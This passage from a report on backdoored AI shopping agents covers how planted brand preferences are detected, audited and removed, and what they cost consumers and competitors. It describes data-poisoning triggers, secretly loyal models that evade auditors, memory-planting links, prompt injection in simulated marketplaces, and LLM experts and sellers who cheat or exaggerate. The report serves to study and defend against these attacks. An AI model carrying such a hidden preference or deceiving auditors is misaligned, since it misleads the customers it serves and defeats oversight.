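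BAIT, the scanner that won the programme's language model rounds, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It uses a side effect of training on a fixed sentence. A model that has learned to produce the sentence after a trigger also tends to finish it without the trigger, once it has the first word. For a candidate text *y*₁, *y*₂, …, the scanner measures the average probability of each next token:

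$$\bar P_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x_j,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are *n* ordinary prompts without a trigger. The averages are usually low in a clean model, because the continuation depends heavily on the prompt, but they stay high from the second token on in a model with a planted sentence. BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible first token, follows the most probable continuations and flags the model if the resulting score exceeds 0.9.

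BAIT was tested on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Three were commercial OpenAI models whose weights were unavailable. BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98, while adapted versions of five older methods averaged 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the competition's language model rounds, BAIT scored 1.00.

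All of those backdoors had a fixed text as the payload, such as a line of propaganda or a command, but the planted brand preferences don't. After "McDonald's", the fast-food model of Li and colleagues might continue with the menu, the opening hours or the price, so no long sequence keeps a high probability across prompts. BAIT would be more likely to catch a seller who planted a web address or a slogan, though a famous slogan might also score high in a clean model that had memorised it.

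A commercial backdoor can also be weaker than the ones these scanners learned to find. Reese and colleagues point out that a low success rate can be enough for an attacker when many people use the model, which fits a seller's position well. They ran the detectors on models that the competition had excluded because their backdoors were too unreliable. In a question-answering round, the detectors' AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05. In a language model round, the four best entries had been perfect on the original models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. That round had only 12 models with weak backdoors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

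Scanners can also raise false alarms. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models often learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these natural Trojans. A clean Llama's habit of naming McDonald's is a shortcut of the same kind, so a scanner sensitive enough to find a paid preference for McDonald's would probably flag that model too.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Their warning concerns backdoors triggered by abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, whereas BAIT earned its perfect score in a competition that used fixed phrases as triggers. They also list agents and models with more than seven billion weights among the areas the programme did not cover.

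### Measuring the agent's internal states

A defender can also monitor the model while it runs. Yang and colleagues tried this on their own sneaker agents with a method called DAN, which performed poorly. Four of the paper's six authors had helped develop DAN, so unfamiliarity with the method does not explain the poor results.

DAN compares a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, with those it produces on clean examples. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape:

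$$M(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state for one of the agent's thoughts, *μ* is the average of *h* over clean examples, and Σ describes how clean examples vary. The researchers took *h* either from the last token of the thought or as an average over all its tokens. They set the threshold to reject 5% of clean validation examples and tested models trained with 50 poisoned traces. In the easier version of the test, the defender knows at which step the trigger appears and checks only the next thought.

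| Attack | Does the defender know the step? | AUROC | Poisoned cases accepted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | No | 74% | 95–96% |
| Query-Attack | Yes | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| Observation-Attack | No | 62–65% | 100% |
| Observation-Attack | Yes | 68–69% | 100% |

An AUROC of 74% is well above chance, but it averages over all possible thresholds. At the threshold the researchers chose, the check flagged 4% to 5% of poisoned Query-Attack cases when the step was unknown. It flagged clean cases at about the same rate, so an alarm was uninformative. Even at the best catch rate in the table, 17%, only about one alarm in 29 would be genuine if 1% of an agent's sessions contained the trigger.

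Yang and colleagues attribute this to the payload being a small part of a long thought. The payload is also an ordinary phrase, so there is no reason to expect the thought's hidden state to be far from those of clean thoughts.

Other methods that use internal states may do better. Reese and colleagues report that *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, can detect backdoor behaviour in language models, often best in the early to middle layers. Lamerton and Roger expect methods with access to a model's internals to succeed where theirs failed, though they did not test any. A probe needs examples of the behaviour to learn from, which a shop won't have if it doesn't know which brand or category to suspect.

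### Questioning the model

Many companies can only audit a model by sending it text and reading its replies. Lamerton and Roger tested how much such *black-box* audits reveal about their disloyal models. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Their behaviour in ordinary chat hardly differed from the original model's.

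The auditors used five techniques: asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private notes, having it continue raw text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand and also varied what the auditors knew.

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate across techniques and models |
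|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can be secretly loyal to somebody | 0% |
| The above, and the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| That models can be secretly loyal, and to whom this one is | 0–17% |

These figures cover the three model sizes and a variant trained without counterexamples. The zeros are convincing because they come from 1,800 answers. The 17% is five out of 30 answers from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%. Three further models, trained on data with smaller poisoned shares, revealed the backdoor in at most 3% of answers, even when the auditors knew which politician was involved.

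The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model. It could not reliably separate the trained models from clean ones until it was given both the politician and the activating situation. Even then, it got behaviour that seemed loyal to the politician from the smallest clean model in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% to 50% for the three trained models.

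A control solved part of that problem by making the comparison inside one model, which removes the need for a clean copy. The researchers repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names in place of the real beneficiary's. The real beneficiary stood out on three of the four scores that Petri gives a conversation. In the simpler audit, the loyalty appeared in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the others.

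Some of these results probably would not transfer to brands. A clean model rarely urges political violence, so a verified example of a model doing so for one politician is strong evidence of a backdoor. But clean models often name famous brands, so an auditor looking for a paid preference has to measure how often the model names the brand.

In other ways, brand backdoors should be easier to audit. The model's loyalty to the politician appeared only with users who held extreme views, whom an auditor has to play convincingly, whereas a shopping backdoor responds to a normal request. Knowing the activating situation did not help the auditors in the political case at all, but an auditor who suspects a backdoor in sneaker recommendations can ask for sneakers many times and count the brands. The answers include the brand names, so the auditor does not need to guess the beneficiary first.

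That makes a search much cheaper. Lamerton and Roger would need about 20 Petri conversations to check each combination of situation and beneficiary, which they consider too expensive for a broad search. With 100 situations and 10 beneficiaries, that is 20,000 conversations. Questioning the model about its loyalties is probably less useful for brands. An agent that learned to prefer Adidas from shopping sessions has not been trained to describe that preference, so it would probably deny having it.

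### Removing the rule

Li and colleagues applied four defences to two of their Llama-3.1-8B models, one poisoned for the fast-food recommendation and one for the false claim, with 200 examples each. They then measured how often the payload still appeared.

| Defence | What it does | Brand named | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 98% |
| Clean fine-tuning | Trains the model further on 200 clean, general questions and answers | 73% | 69% |
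| Pruning | Removes half of the weights, chosen as the least important | 71% | 79% |
| CleanGen | Replaces suspicious words while the model writes | 76% | 90% |
| CROW | Trains the model further to keep its internal states consistent between layers | 90% | 93% |

An unpoisoned Llama names McDonald's 33% of the time, so a perfect defence would bring the first column down to 33%. Pruning removed about 40% of the increase above that baseline, clean fine-tuning 36%, CleanGen 33% and CROW 10%. Pruning and CROW also made the model's answers to other questions slightly worse.

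Li and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that the backdoor survives because its trigger and payload fit together naturally. McDonald's does not fit naturally in a list of AI companies, yet the false claim survived about as well as the brand preference. The older attacks, which have odder triggers, also survived. After clean fine-tuning on the brand task, they succeeded 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 73% for AutoBackdoor. Only CROW was clearly less effective against the natural trigger. The simpler explanation is that none of the four defences works well on open-ended answers.

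The natural trigger made a much larger difference to detection. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether a question contained a trigger, it caught nearly all questions with inserted nonsense words, 40% to 70% of those with subtler insertions, and 5% to 8% of those with AutoBackdoor's trigger.

Clean retraining did work completely on one task. The poisoned reviewer of scientific papers recommended acceptance in up to 56% of triggered cases, but after three passes over new, clean reviews, the rate was 0% at every poisoning level tested. Li and colleagues think that relearning a complex skill displaces the backdoor. Two other differences could also explain the result. The clean data came from the same task as the poisoned data, whereas the brand models were retrained on 200 general questions that probably had little to do with fast food. The reviewer's backdoor was also the weakest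 before retraining.

A shop could test the first of these explanations by retraining its agent on clean sessions from the category it suspects. In tests of other attacks, training on honest examples about Joe Biden halved the planted slant against him, but the *BadAgent* backdoors, whose triggers would not appear in clean data, still worked at least 90% of the time after further clean training. A backdoor with an everyday trigger such as "sneakers" should be easier to weaken, because clean sessions would contain the trigger.

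Removal is much easier when the defender knows the trigger. One TrojAI team reconstructed the triggers hidden in language-processing models and used them to retrain the models, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Similarly, a defender could look for a brand preference by counting recommendations to find a suspicious category, then train the model on varied, honest choices in that category.

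A defender would still struggle to confirm that the repair worked. If a model named McDonald's 96% of the time before the repair and 45% of the time after it, the model may retain part of the rule, or it may be clean and just name McDonald's more often than another clean model does. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that some of the vulnerability may remain after any repair.

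A company that did its own fine-tuning can do better by discarding the agent, removing the suspect traces and training again from the original model. With fewer than 2,000 traces, as in the sneaker experiments, retraining takes little compute. A company that downloaded a finished agent from an unknown publisher cannot do this and would have to replace the agent.

### Protecting an agent in use

No check described so far would reliably find a well-made backdoor that favors a brand, so an operator needs to limit the damage while the agent is running. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters at run time and continuous monitoring. For a shopping agent, the first two include comparing the chat template packaged with the model to the original publisher's version.

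**Comparing independent models.** An operator can send a sample of requests to a second model from another company and compare the two models' choices. A rule planted in one model's weights or template will usually be absent from the other. But if both models were fine-tuned on the same purchased traces, they could share the same rule.

Models without backdoors also disagree with each other, so a single difference between the operator's agent and an outside model is weak evidence of a backdoor. A stronger sign is that the agent keeps choosing one seller in a category while several outside models don't. Agreement doesn't prove safety, because the agent and the outside models may all read the same forged web review, which can mislead them all.

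A test like Chu and Hou's needs only one model. The operator swaps the brand names in a set of listings and leaves everything else unchanged. If the agent buys Adidas both before and after the swap, it is choosing by brand rather than by the shoe's other features, and the operator can correct that without knowing who introduced the preference.

The Query-Attack agent adds "Adidas" to its first search even though the customer never mentioned the brand. Ordinary software outside the model can compare the search terms with the request and remove the brand, whatever the model's weights contain. The agent might still pick Adidas from the results, but it would at least see the alternatives.

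An agent backdoored with the Observation-Attack searches normally, but an operator could hide brand names from it until it has chosen a product. That removes the trigger, but it also removes real information about quality and doesn't help a customer who wants a particular brand. Yang and colleagues did not test either measure.

**Logging choices by seller.** A log is useful only if it records the options the agent had as well as the one it chose. For each session, it should include the request, the products returned and their order, the memory entries and documents the agent loaded, the services it called, its choice, and the model version. The operator can then compare each seller's share of purchases with the share expected from price, rating and position, using the kind of estimate that Allouah and colleagues made for their mock shop.

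Routine logs also make it practical to search for an unknown trigger. Checking 100 categories for a strong preference takes roughly 3,200 queries, and a busy shop's customers already make that many. The shop still needs a reference to compare the logs against, such as the previous model's choices or the orders that customers placed themselves. The clearest warning is a sudden jump in one seller's share when the model changes, but there will be no jump if the backdoor was there from the first day.

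To catch attacks like the Thought-Attack, the operator also has to count how often the agent calls each supplier's service.

**Limiting what enters memory.** A rule that only the user may add memories would not stop the links that Microsoft found, because their text appears in the message box as if the user had typed it. The assistant's software has to treat text from a link as outside content and ask the user before storing anything from it.

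An assistant can safely remember facts about the user, such as "wears size 43". A judgement about a company, such as "trusts this shop", is worth money to the shop, so the software should store it only after the user has confirmed it in a separate step. The software should also record the date of each entry and the page or conversation it came from. The user can then see which memories influenced a recommendation, and an investigator who finds one planted entry can search for others from the same source.

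For documents that a whole firm's agents share, the equivalent measure is to restrict who can edit them and record every change.

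## What does it cost consumers, and what does it do to competition?

A customer whose agent secretly favours one seller can end up with a less suitable product, pay more than necessary, or lose money to a fraudster. Customers whose agents are unbiased also lose out, because once they know that some agents are biased, they have less reason to follow any agent's advice. Rival sellers lose sales too, sometimes many, even when each customer loses very little.

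### A worse match

A drop in WebShop's reward is a rough measure of lost quality. In the sneaker experiments, 50 poisoned traces cut the reward by about 22% when the trigger was in the request and by 27% when it was in the search results.

The reward measures only how well a purchase matches the request, so it leaves out comfort and durability, which requests rarely mention, and the time and postage spent on returns. It also leaves out overpayment within the customer's budget. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how unevenly the loss falls. For example, a customer whose size Adidas stocks may lose nothing, while another gets shoes that don't fit.

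An untampered agent can also give bad advice. The Australian consumer group CHOICE found in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that chatbots occasionally suggested good products but could just as quickly suggest poor ones. A backdoor does less harm when it replaces a mediocre recommendation than a careful one, so the harm to customers should grow as untampered agents improve.

### A higher price

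Even mild influence over an agent can be worth a lot to a seller. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications. They added one sentence to one product, such as a claim that it was a best-seller, and then raised that product's price in steps of up to 26%. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the premium at which the model stops preferring the product:

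$$PE=\inf\{\,g : S(g)\le \tfrac12\,\}$$

The price-equivalent of a sentence or framing is the percentage by which the product it promotes can cost more than the other product and still win half of the model's choices. Six of the sentences and framings tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On $100 headphones, the strongest would let a seller charge about $21 more and still win half the choices. A tester who compared products only at equal prices would see little difference between the weakest and the strongest of the six.

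Buecheler and colleagues accept that paying something extra for a best-seller may be reasonable, because popularity can be a sign of quality. A planted preference is no evidence of quality, so the customer gets nothing for the premium. The premium could also be much larger. The agent that Muhamed and colleagues trained to buy $690 sneakers had learned to ignore the customer's budget.

Steering can also lower prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a theoretical model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an assistant deliberately biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. This presumably works because the seller has to lower its price to be recommended. But a seller with a backdoor is recommended at any price the agent will accept.

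### Fraud, and doubt about honest agents

A customer steered to a poorly matched product loses part of the purchase price, while one steered to a fake shop loses all of it and perhaps their card details too. Fraudsters also have less to fear from discovery than established brands, which have reputations to lose. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Fractl found models recommending even a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, though that is the worst case, not the average.

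The loss of trust can be larger than the direct losses. Suppose an honest agent saves its user *g* dollars per purchase, a compromised one costs its user *h* dollars, and a share *q* of agents is compromised. A user who cannot tell which kind they have should follow the advice only if

$$(1-q)\,g > q\,h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<\frac{g}{g+h}$$

If an uncompromised agent saves a consumer $10 per purchase and a compromised one costs them $30, following the advice stops being worthwhile on average once a quarter of agents are compromised. If consumers then ignore the advice, those with uncompromised agents lose the $10 savings on every purchase.

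In a survey by Synchrony and Oxford Economics, three-quarters of respondents said they would shop less with a brand, or leave it, if its assistant recommended a poor product, according to Scripps News' *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*. Consumers can also blame a company for an error it did not make. FashionUnited reports that 58% of consumers trusted a brand or product less after a language model gave wrong information about it, and 16% abandoned the purchase. So if an attacker plants a false claim about a rival's shoes, some customers may trust the rival less even after learning that the claim is false.

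### How far people follow the advice

Surveys differ widely on how many people would let AI buy things for them, partly because their questions differ. Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers in January whether they would let AI make purchase decisions. At most 11% agreed, and that was for cheap things such as household supplies, while 31% would let it narrow their choice of those supplies. Accenture asked whether people would let an agent make the final purchase within limits they set, such as a budget or preferred brands, and 32% said yes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Would you let AI pick your next purchase?* Accenture surveyed more than 25,000 people in 16 countries, so nationality may also explain some of the gap.

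Reports of what people actually do are also inconsistent. Scripps News cites research in which consumers rejected about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggested. ConsumerAffairs' *How much do you trust AI to recommend product purchases?* reports an Idea Grove survey in which only 2% of US consumers said they would buy from an unfamiliar brand on AI advice without checking elsewhere first. But Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Gen Z shoppers act on AI recommendations without third party verification* reports a Rithum survey of 1,046 online shoppers in the US and Britain, in which 64% of those aged 18 to 27 had bought something on AI advice without checking it. In the same survey, 95% of shoppers said they did not check what the models told them against the brand's website.

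If the Idea Grove answers are accurate, an unknown seller would gain less from a backdoor than a famous seller would, because customers would look up the unknown seller.

*Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported in September on a SmartCustomer survey in which some shoppers regretted following AI advice. Most consumers in the survey said that AI companies bear at least some responsibility for the integrity of the sources behind their recommendations. SmartCustomer has a commercial interest in that answer because it is a review platform with a ChatGPT app that supplies its reviews to shoppers. When it was called Sitejabber, its ratings included reviews that customers gave at the point of sale, before they had tried the product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an order against it, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *FTC Announces Final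 Order Against AI-Enabled Review Platform Sitejabber*.

Another survey, of 1,000 consumers for the product-data company Akeneo, found far more satisfaction. E-Commerce Times reports that 84% of those who had bought something on an AI recommendation called the experience positive. Neither survey measures covert steering well, because a customer who got decent shoes and never learned that a better pair was available would count as satisfied.

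### Does noticing help?

Controlled experiments are more informative because the researchers know which way they steered each person. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant before a hypothetical purchase. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, asked about their preferences and subtly promoted one product. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had promoted the other one.

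In that experiment, 61% of participants noticed the steering, and it had a somewhat weaker but still significant effect on them than on those who did not. In the Kindle book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed when the chatbot tried to persuade them. The difference in detection may come from the set-up, since it is easier to spot which product an assistant favours when there are only two than in a catalogue of 5,495 books.

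The warning and "Sponsored" labels in that experiment lowered the share of participants who chose a promoted book, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The chatbots' methods also matter for rival sellers. The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books, but the features most closely associated with a sale were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbots rarely made things up. Most of the steering consisted of saying less about the alternatives, so participants could not have caught it by checking facts.

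When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five points after persuasion and by an insignificant 1.2 points after ordinary search. Most participants who had kept their book before the disclosure still kept it. One reason may be that the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the rest.

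The other books made up four-fifths of the catalogue. They received 77.6% of choices on the search page but only 38.8% after persuasion, so their writers lost half their readers, although customers who could happily read either book lost almost nothing.

### A brand with a tenth of the market

A simple calculation shows what a backdoor could do to a whole market. Suppose a brand holds 10% of sales and 30% of buyers start using a compromised agent that picks the brand 78% of the time. The figure of 78% is the success rate of the Observation-Attack on the sneaker agent. With *s*₀ for the brand's original share, *a* for the share of buyers who use the agent and *r* for the rate at which it picks the brand, the new share is

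$$s_1=(1-a)\,s_0+a\,r = 0.7\times 0.10+0.3\times 0.78 = 0.304$$

The brand's market share rises from 10% to about 30%. Its rivals' combined share falls from 90% to 69.6%, so they lose about 23% of their sales although no price or product has changed.

The 78% applies only to sessions in which the brand appeared in the search results. The 30% is an assumption about the share of buyers that one compromised agent, or several copies of it, reaches. It is close to Accenture's 32% and almost three times Gartner's 11%. The table shows how the result depends on these assumptions.

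| Assumption | Brand's new share | Rivals' lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of buyers use the agent | 30.4% | 22.7% |
| As above, but the brand appears in only half of the agent's searches | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| 30% ask the agent, but follow only four in ten of its suggestions | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 11% of buyers use the agent | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| 5% of buyers use the agent | 13.4% | 3.8% |

Even the smaller losses could hurt a seller. One that keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales and ends the year with a profit of 8% of sales would lose all of that profit if its sales fell by a fifth.

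The backdoor also weakens the brand's incentive to keep its prices down. In the main example, 23.4 of its 30.4 points of market share come from the compromised agent. If the agent ignored price and each 1% price rise reduced the brand's sales to other customers by 4%, the same rise would reduce its total sales by only 0.9%, so its revenue would increase. The brand could keep raising its price until customers noticed or reached their budgets.

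### New sellers and better products

A newcomer loses 23% of its sales, as established rivals do, but it may not survive the loss. If it needs 5% of the market to cover its costs and would win 6% without the backdoor, the attack leaves it with 4.6%.

An unknown seller can often overcome a model's usual preference for famous brands by making a slightly better offer, as the skincare tests by Chu and Hou showed. A strong backdoor prevents this for every buyer whose agent has it.

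Small sellers might use backdoors, since a few dozen poisoned traces cost less than a national advertising campaign. But established brands can pay a platform insider or a data supplier for longer. There is little research on whether backdoors would help small sellers or established brands more. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) notes that economists' work on market entry and dominance has largely not been applied to markets of AI agents.

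Every seller has less incentive to improve its products. In the main example, a rival that makes a better shoe can win over only the 70% of buyers who don't use the agent and the 22% of the agent's purchases that go to other brands, about 77% of the market in total. Research that was barely worth funding would no longer be. The brand the attack favors has even less reason to improve, because more than three-quarters of its sales don't depend on the quality of its shoes.

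### Spending to keep up

Sellers who suspect a rival of steering agents' recommendations may start doing it too. Suppose two sellers each earn 100, and either can spend 10 on manipulating agents to take 20 from the other. If only one does, it ends up with 110 and the other with 80. If both do, the gains cancel out and each has 90. Each seller earns more by steering, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on generative engine optimization, describes models that treat attacks on search engines as prisoner's dilemmas too.

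That survey warns that a test of one seller's rewriting does not predict what happens once many sellers rewrite their text. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) tested this by raising the share of competitors with optimized pages from zero to 80%. As the share rose, every existing method it tested gave sellers less visibility in the model's answers. At 80%, sellers who used a single rewriting strategy were less visible than they would have been if nobody had optimized. The paper's own method, which takes competitors' text into account, did better, so sellers have a reason to keep paying for newer methods.

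Some of this spending gives buyers better information. *E-GEO* (2025) rewrote product listings and measured how language models re-ranked them. The most effective rewrites kept to the facts, stated concrete attributes and made products easier to compare. With a simple defence, the models favoured better content over manipulation. The study measured only product rank, so it does not establish that shoppers were better off.

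A platform that wants to penalize manipulation has to tell misleading rewrites from honest improvements. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models this as a repeated game in which sellers adapt to each defence. In the model, the platform's best defence gets weaker as sellers with good content become more likely to manipulate heavily, presumably because penalizing manipulation then also penalizes the best sellers.

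When sellers compete over wording, tool descriptions can stop being useful. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets of ten real data tools each, one for Amazon data and one for Instagram data. They ran every tool on every target in advance, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions in each market. In each round, one agent per tool could rewrite its tool's description, and its only instruction was to get the tool chosen more often. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions.

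All five models that played the sellers claimed more and more in their tool descriptions, including data that the tools usually failed to return. The most capable tool lost at least ten points of market share in seven of the ten combinations of model and platform. When four of the models wrote the descriptions, buyers still ended up with tools that worked. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote them, the descriptions became so similar that buyers chose by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon questions, where a random choice would succeed 28% of the time, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram questions.

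The experiment used real tools, but the researchers held prices equal and hid vendor names and usage counts, which real buyers could use to tell good tools from bad. They did not tamper with the buyers or tell the sellers to lie. Sellers competing against a backdoored agent would have a stronger motive to exaggerate, and their exaggerations would also mislead buyers whose agents were clean.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested manipulation in a simulated market of agents. When weaker models did the buying, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the manipulative seller, while other models, such as GPT-4.1, mostly resisted. The same attack can therefore take all of a rival's sales or very few, depending on which models its customers use.

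### A platform and its sellers learn to exploit the same agent

No market simulation described here includes a planted backdoor. The closest is by Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, where a platform and its sellers exploit biases that the shopping agent already has. No language model takes part. A formula plays the agent and gives product *i* the appeal

$$U_i=\alpha q_i-\beta p_i+B_i$$

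Here *qᵢ* is the product's quality and *pᵢ* its price, with weights α = 0.15 and β = 0.30. The formula that Allouah and colleagues used for their mock shop converts the products' scores into the agent's chance of choosing each one. *Bᵢ* is the sum of the agent's biases, and Affonso took their sizes from published measurements. The largest source for position bias is the same mock-shop study, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

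| Feature of the listing | Added to the product's appeal |
|---|---|
| One of the first three places | 0.90 |
| First place, in addition | 0.40 |
| Last place | 0.15 |
| The platform's endorsement badge | 1.20 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.35 |
| Manipulative description | 0.50 per level, up to three levels; less in places the agent overlooks |
| A decoy that makes the product look better | 0.40 |

Six sellers offer products with qualities from 0.90 down to 0.20 and prices from 0.49 down to 0.32. The platform decides how much sellers' payments affect the ranking, who gets the badge and whether to show a decoy. Each seller decides how much to bid and how heavily to manipulate its description. They all learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, repeating whatever has earned them most. Affonso measures the customer's gain as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100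 runs.

| Who adapts | Customer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| The platform and the sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects simply added up, the customer would lose 17.4% when both adapt, but the actual loss is more than twice that. Affonso calls the pattern *vertical tacit collusion* because a platform and its suppliers end up working against the customer without communicating or agreeing on anything.

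Whether sellers' manipulation helps or harms customers depends on the ranking. Manipulation raised the customer's gain by 7% to 9% when quality had any weight in the ranking, even a third, but reduced it by 69% when the ranking depended entirely on payments. Affonso argues that manipulation can help because better sellers earn more per sale and can afford to invest more in their descriptions. But his formula for sellers' profits deducts their bids and not their spending on manipulation, so a better explanation is that manipulation works best in prominent places, and a quality ranking gives those places to the best products.

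Ranking also matters so much largely because of the chosen weights. On quality and price alone, the best product's appeal exceeds the worst's by only 0.054, which makes it about 6% more likely to win a direct comparison, while being ranked first adds 1.30 to a product's appeal. The simulated agent hardly judges the products itself, so a customer does well only if the platform has put good products at the top. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from joint adaptation fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. Newer models that weigh products more carefully would reduce it further.

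The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a planted preference would do. For a backdoored agent to pick one of six otherwise equal products 78% of the time, the backdoor would have to add about 2.9 to that product's appeal, more than first place and the badge add together. If it added that much to the worst product in the fair market, while the platform still ranked by quality and put its badge on the best product, the agent would buy the worst product about half the time, and the customer's gain would fall from 0.303 to about 0.10. In this model, an honest ranking protects customers from manipulative descriptions, but it would not protect them from a strong backdoor. If the backdoor favoured the best product, customers would gain and only rival sellers would lose.

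### Who keeps the savings from an honest assistant

How much a manipulated agent harms a customer also depends on how much an honest one would have helped after sellers adjusted to it. Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, with language models playing the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Nobody manipulates the assistants. The daily rate starts at about $70, below the seller's cost of $80, and two fees make up the difference. Renters can avoid one fee by refuelling the car and the other by cancelling a pre-selected extra online. An assistant can cancel the extra for them.

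Half of the 200 renters received an assistant. When sellers' prices and fees were held fixed, assistants that could cancel the extra themselves saved their users $13.70 per day. Once sellers could respond, they lowered fees and raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of that came from lower bills, and $3.70 came from assisted renters getting a car when unassisted renters sometimes failed to finish a booking.

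An assistant with a hidden preference for one rental firm would probably still book a car, so its user would keep the $3.70. The user could lose the $5.00, which depends on the assistant comparing offers and cancelling the extra even when that costs the favoured firm money. Sellers can also block an assistant openly. When sellers allowed cancellation only by phone, renters with assistants cancelled in time in at most 13% of cases.

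Economic theory suggests that renters without an assistant would pay for other people's savings through the higher daily rate. A version of the market with fixed rules instead of language models predicted that they would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In the language-model market, the average extra cost was $0.40, with a confidence interval from −$0.60 to $1.30, so there may be no extra cost. The result depended on how sellers priced. Unassisted renters paid more in the market where sellers relied most on fees. They tended to save money where sellers followed a pricing tool that dropped the fees, though most of the differences were too uncertain to separate from zero.

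The simulated renters read the contract terms on 83% of days, whereas studies of online shoppers suggest that 0.1% to 1% of people open a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao therefore describe their market as one possible case rather than a forecast.

### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

Customers often cannot judge the quality of services such as financial advice or car repair, even after buying them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 as both the experts and the customers. Four experts sell treatments to four customers, each of whom has either a small or a large problem and does not know which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer gets 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either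 way.

A careful buyer would look at the expert's profit on each treatment. Suppose buyers can see which treatment they receive. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 on either, so the expert has no reason to lie and a buyer gains 5 on average. An expert who charges 3 and 6 looks cheaper but earns nothing on the expensive treatment. That expert will give everyone the cheap one, and the buyer's average gain falls to 2. The GPT-5.1 buyers concentrated on price and ignored how the prices affected the seller's incentives.

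Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and so most buyers entered the market. The experts kept cheating, however, unless the researchers told them to care about the customer's outcome or fairness. Sales were much more concentrated among a few experts than in earlier experiments with human participants. Letting buyers recognise experts who had cheated them had no consistent effect on welfare.

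People choosing an AI shopping assistant also cannot easily tell whether its advice is honest. If they choose by price, an assistant that is free because sellers pay for its recommendations will beat one that charges a fee and takes nothing from sellers. This is an inference from the simulation, which did not include assistants. In the one-round version, making experts liable for solving the customer's problem worked reliably as a remedy. Every buyer took part and received adequate treatment, although experts could still overcharge.

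## Which laws and platform rules apply?

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom already bans businesses from misleading customers, whatever technology they use. How well those bans apply to a preference hidden in an agent depends on who planted it.

### An outsider poisons the model or its data

Suppose a data supplier secretly adds sneaker-shopping sessions biased toward Adidas to the traces that a shop buys for its agent. The agent then misleads customers without the shop's knowledge. The shop can sue the supplier for fraud if it can show that the supplier planted the sessions deliberately, but the supplier could answer that its records happen to come from people who like Adidas. A shop that downloaded a finished model has even less legal recourse, because open licences usually disclaim all warranties and the publisher may be anonymous.

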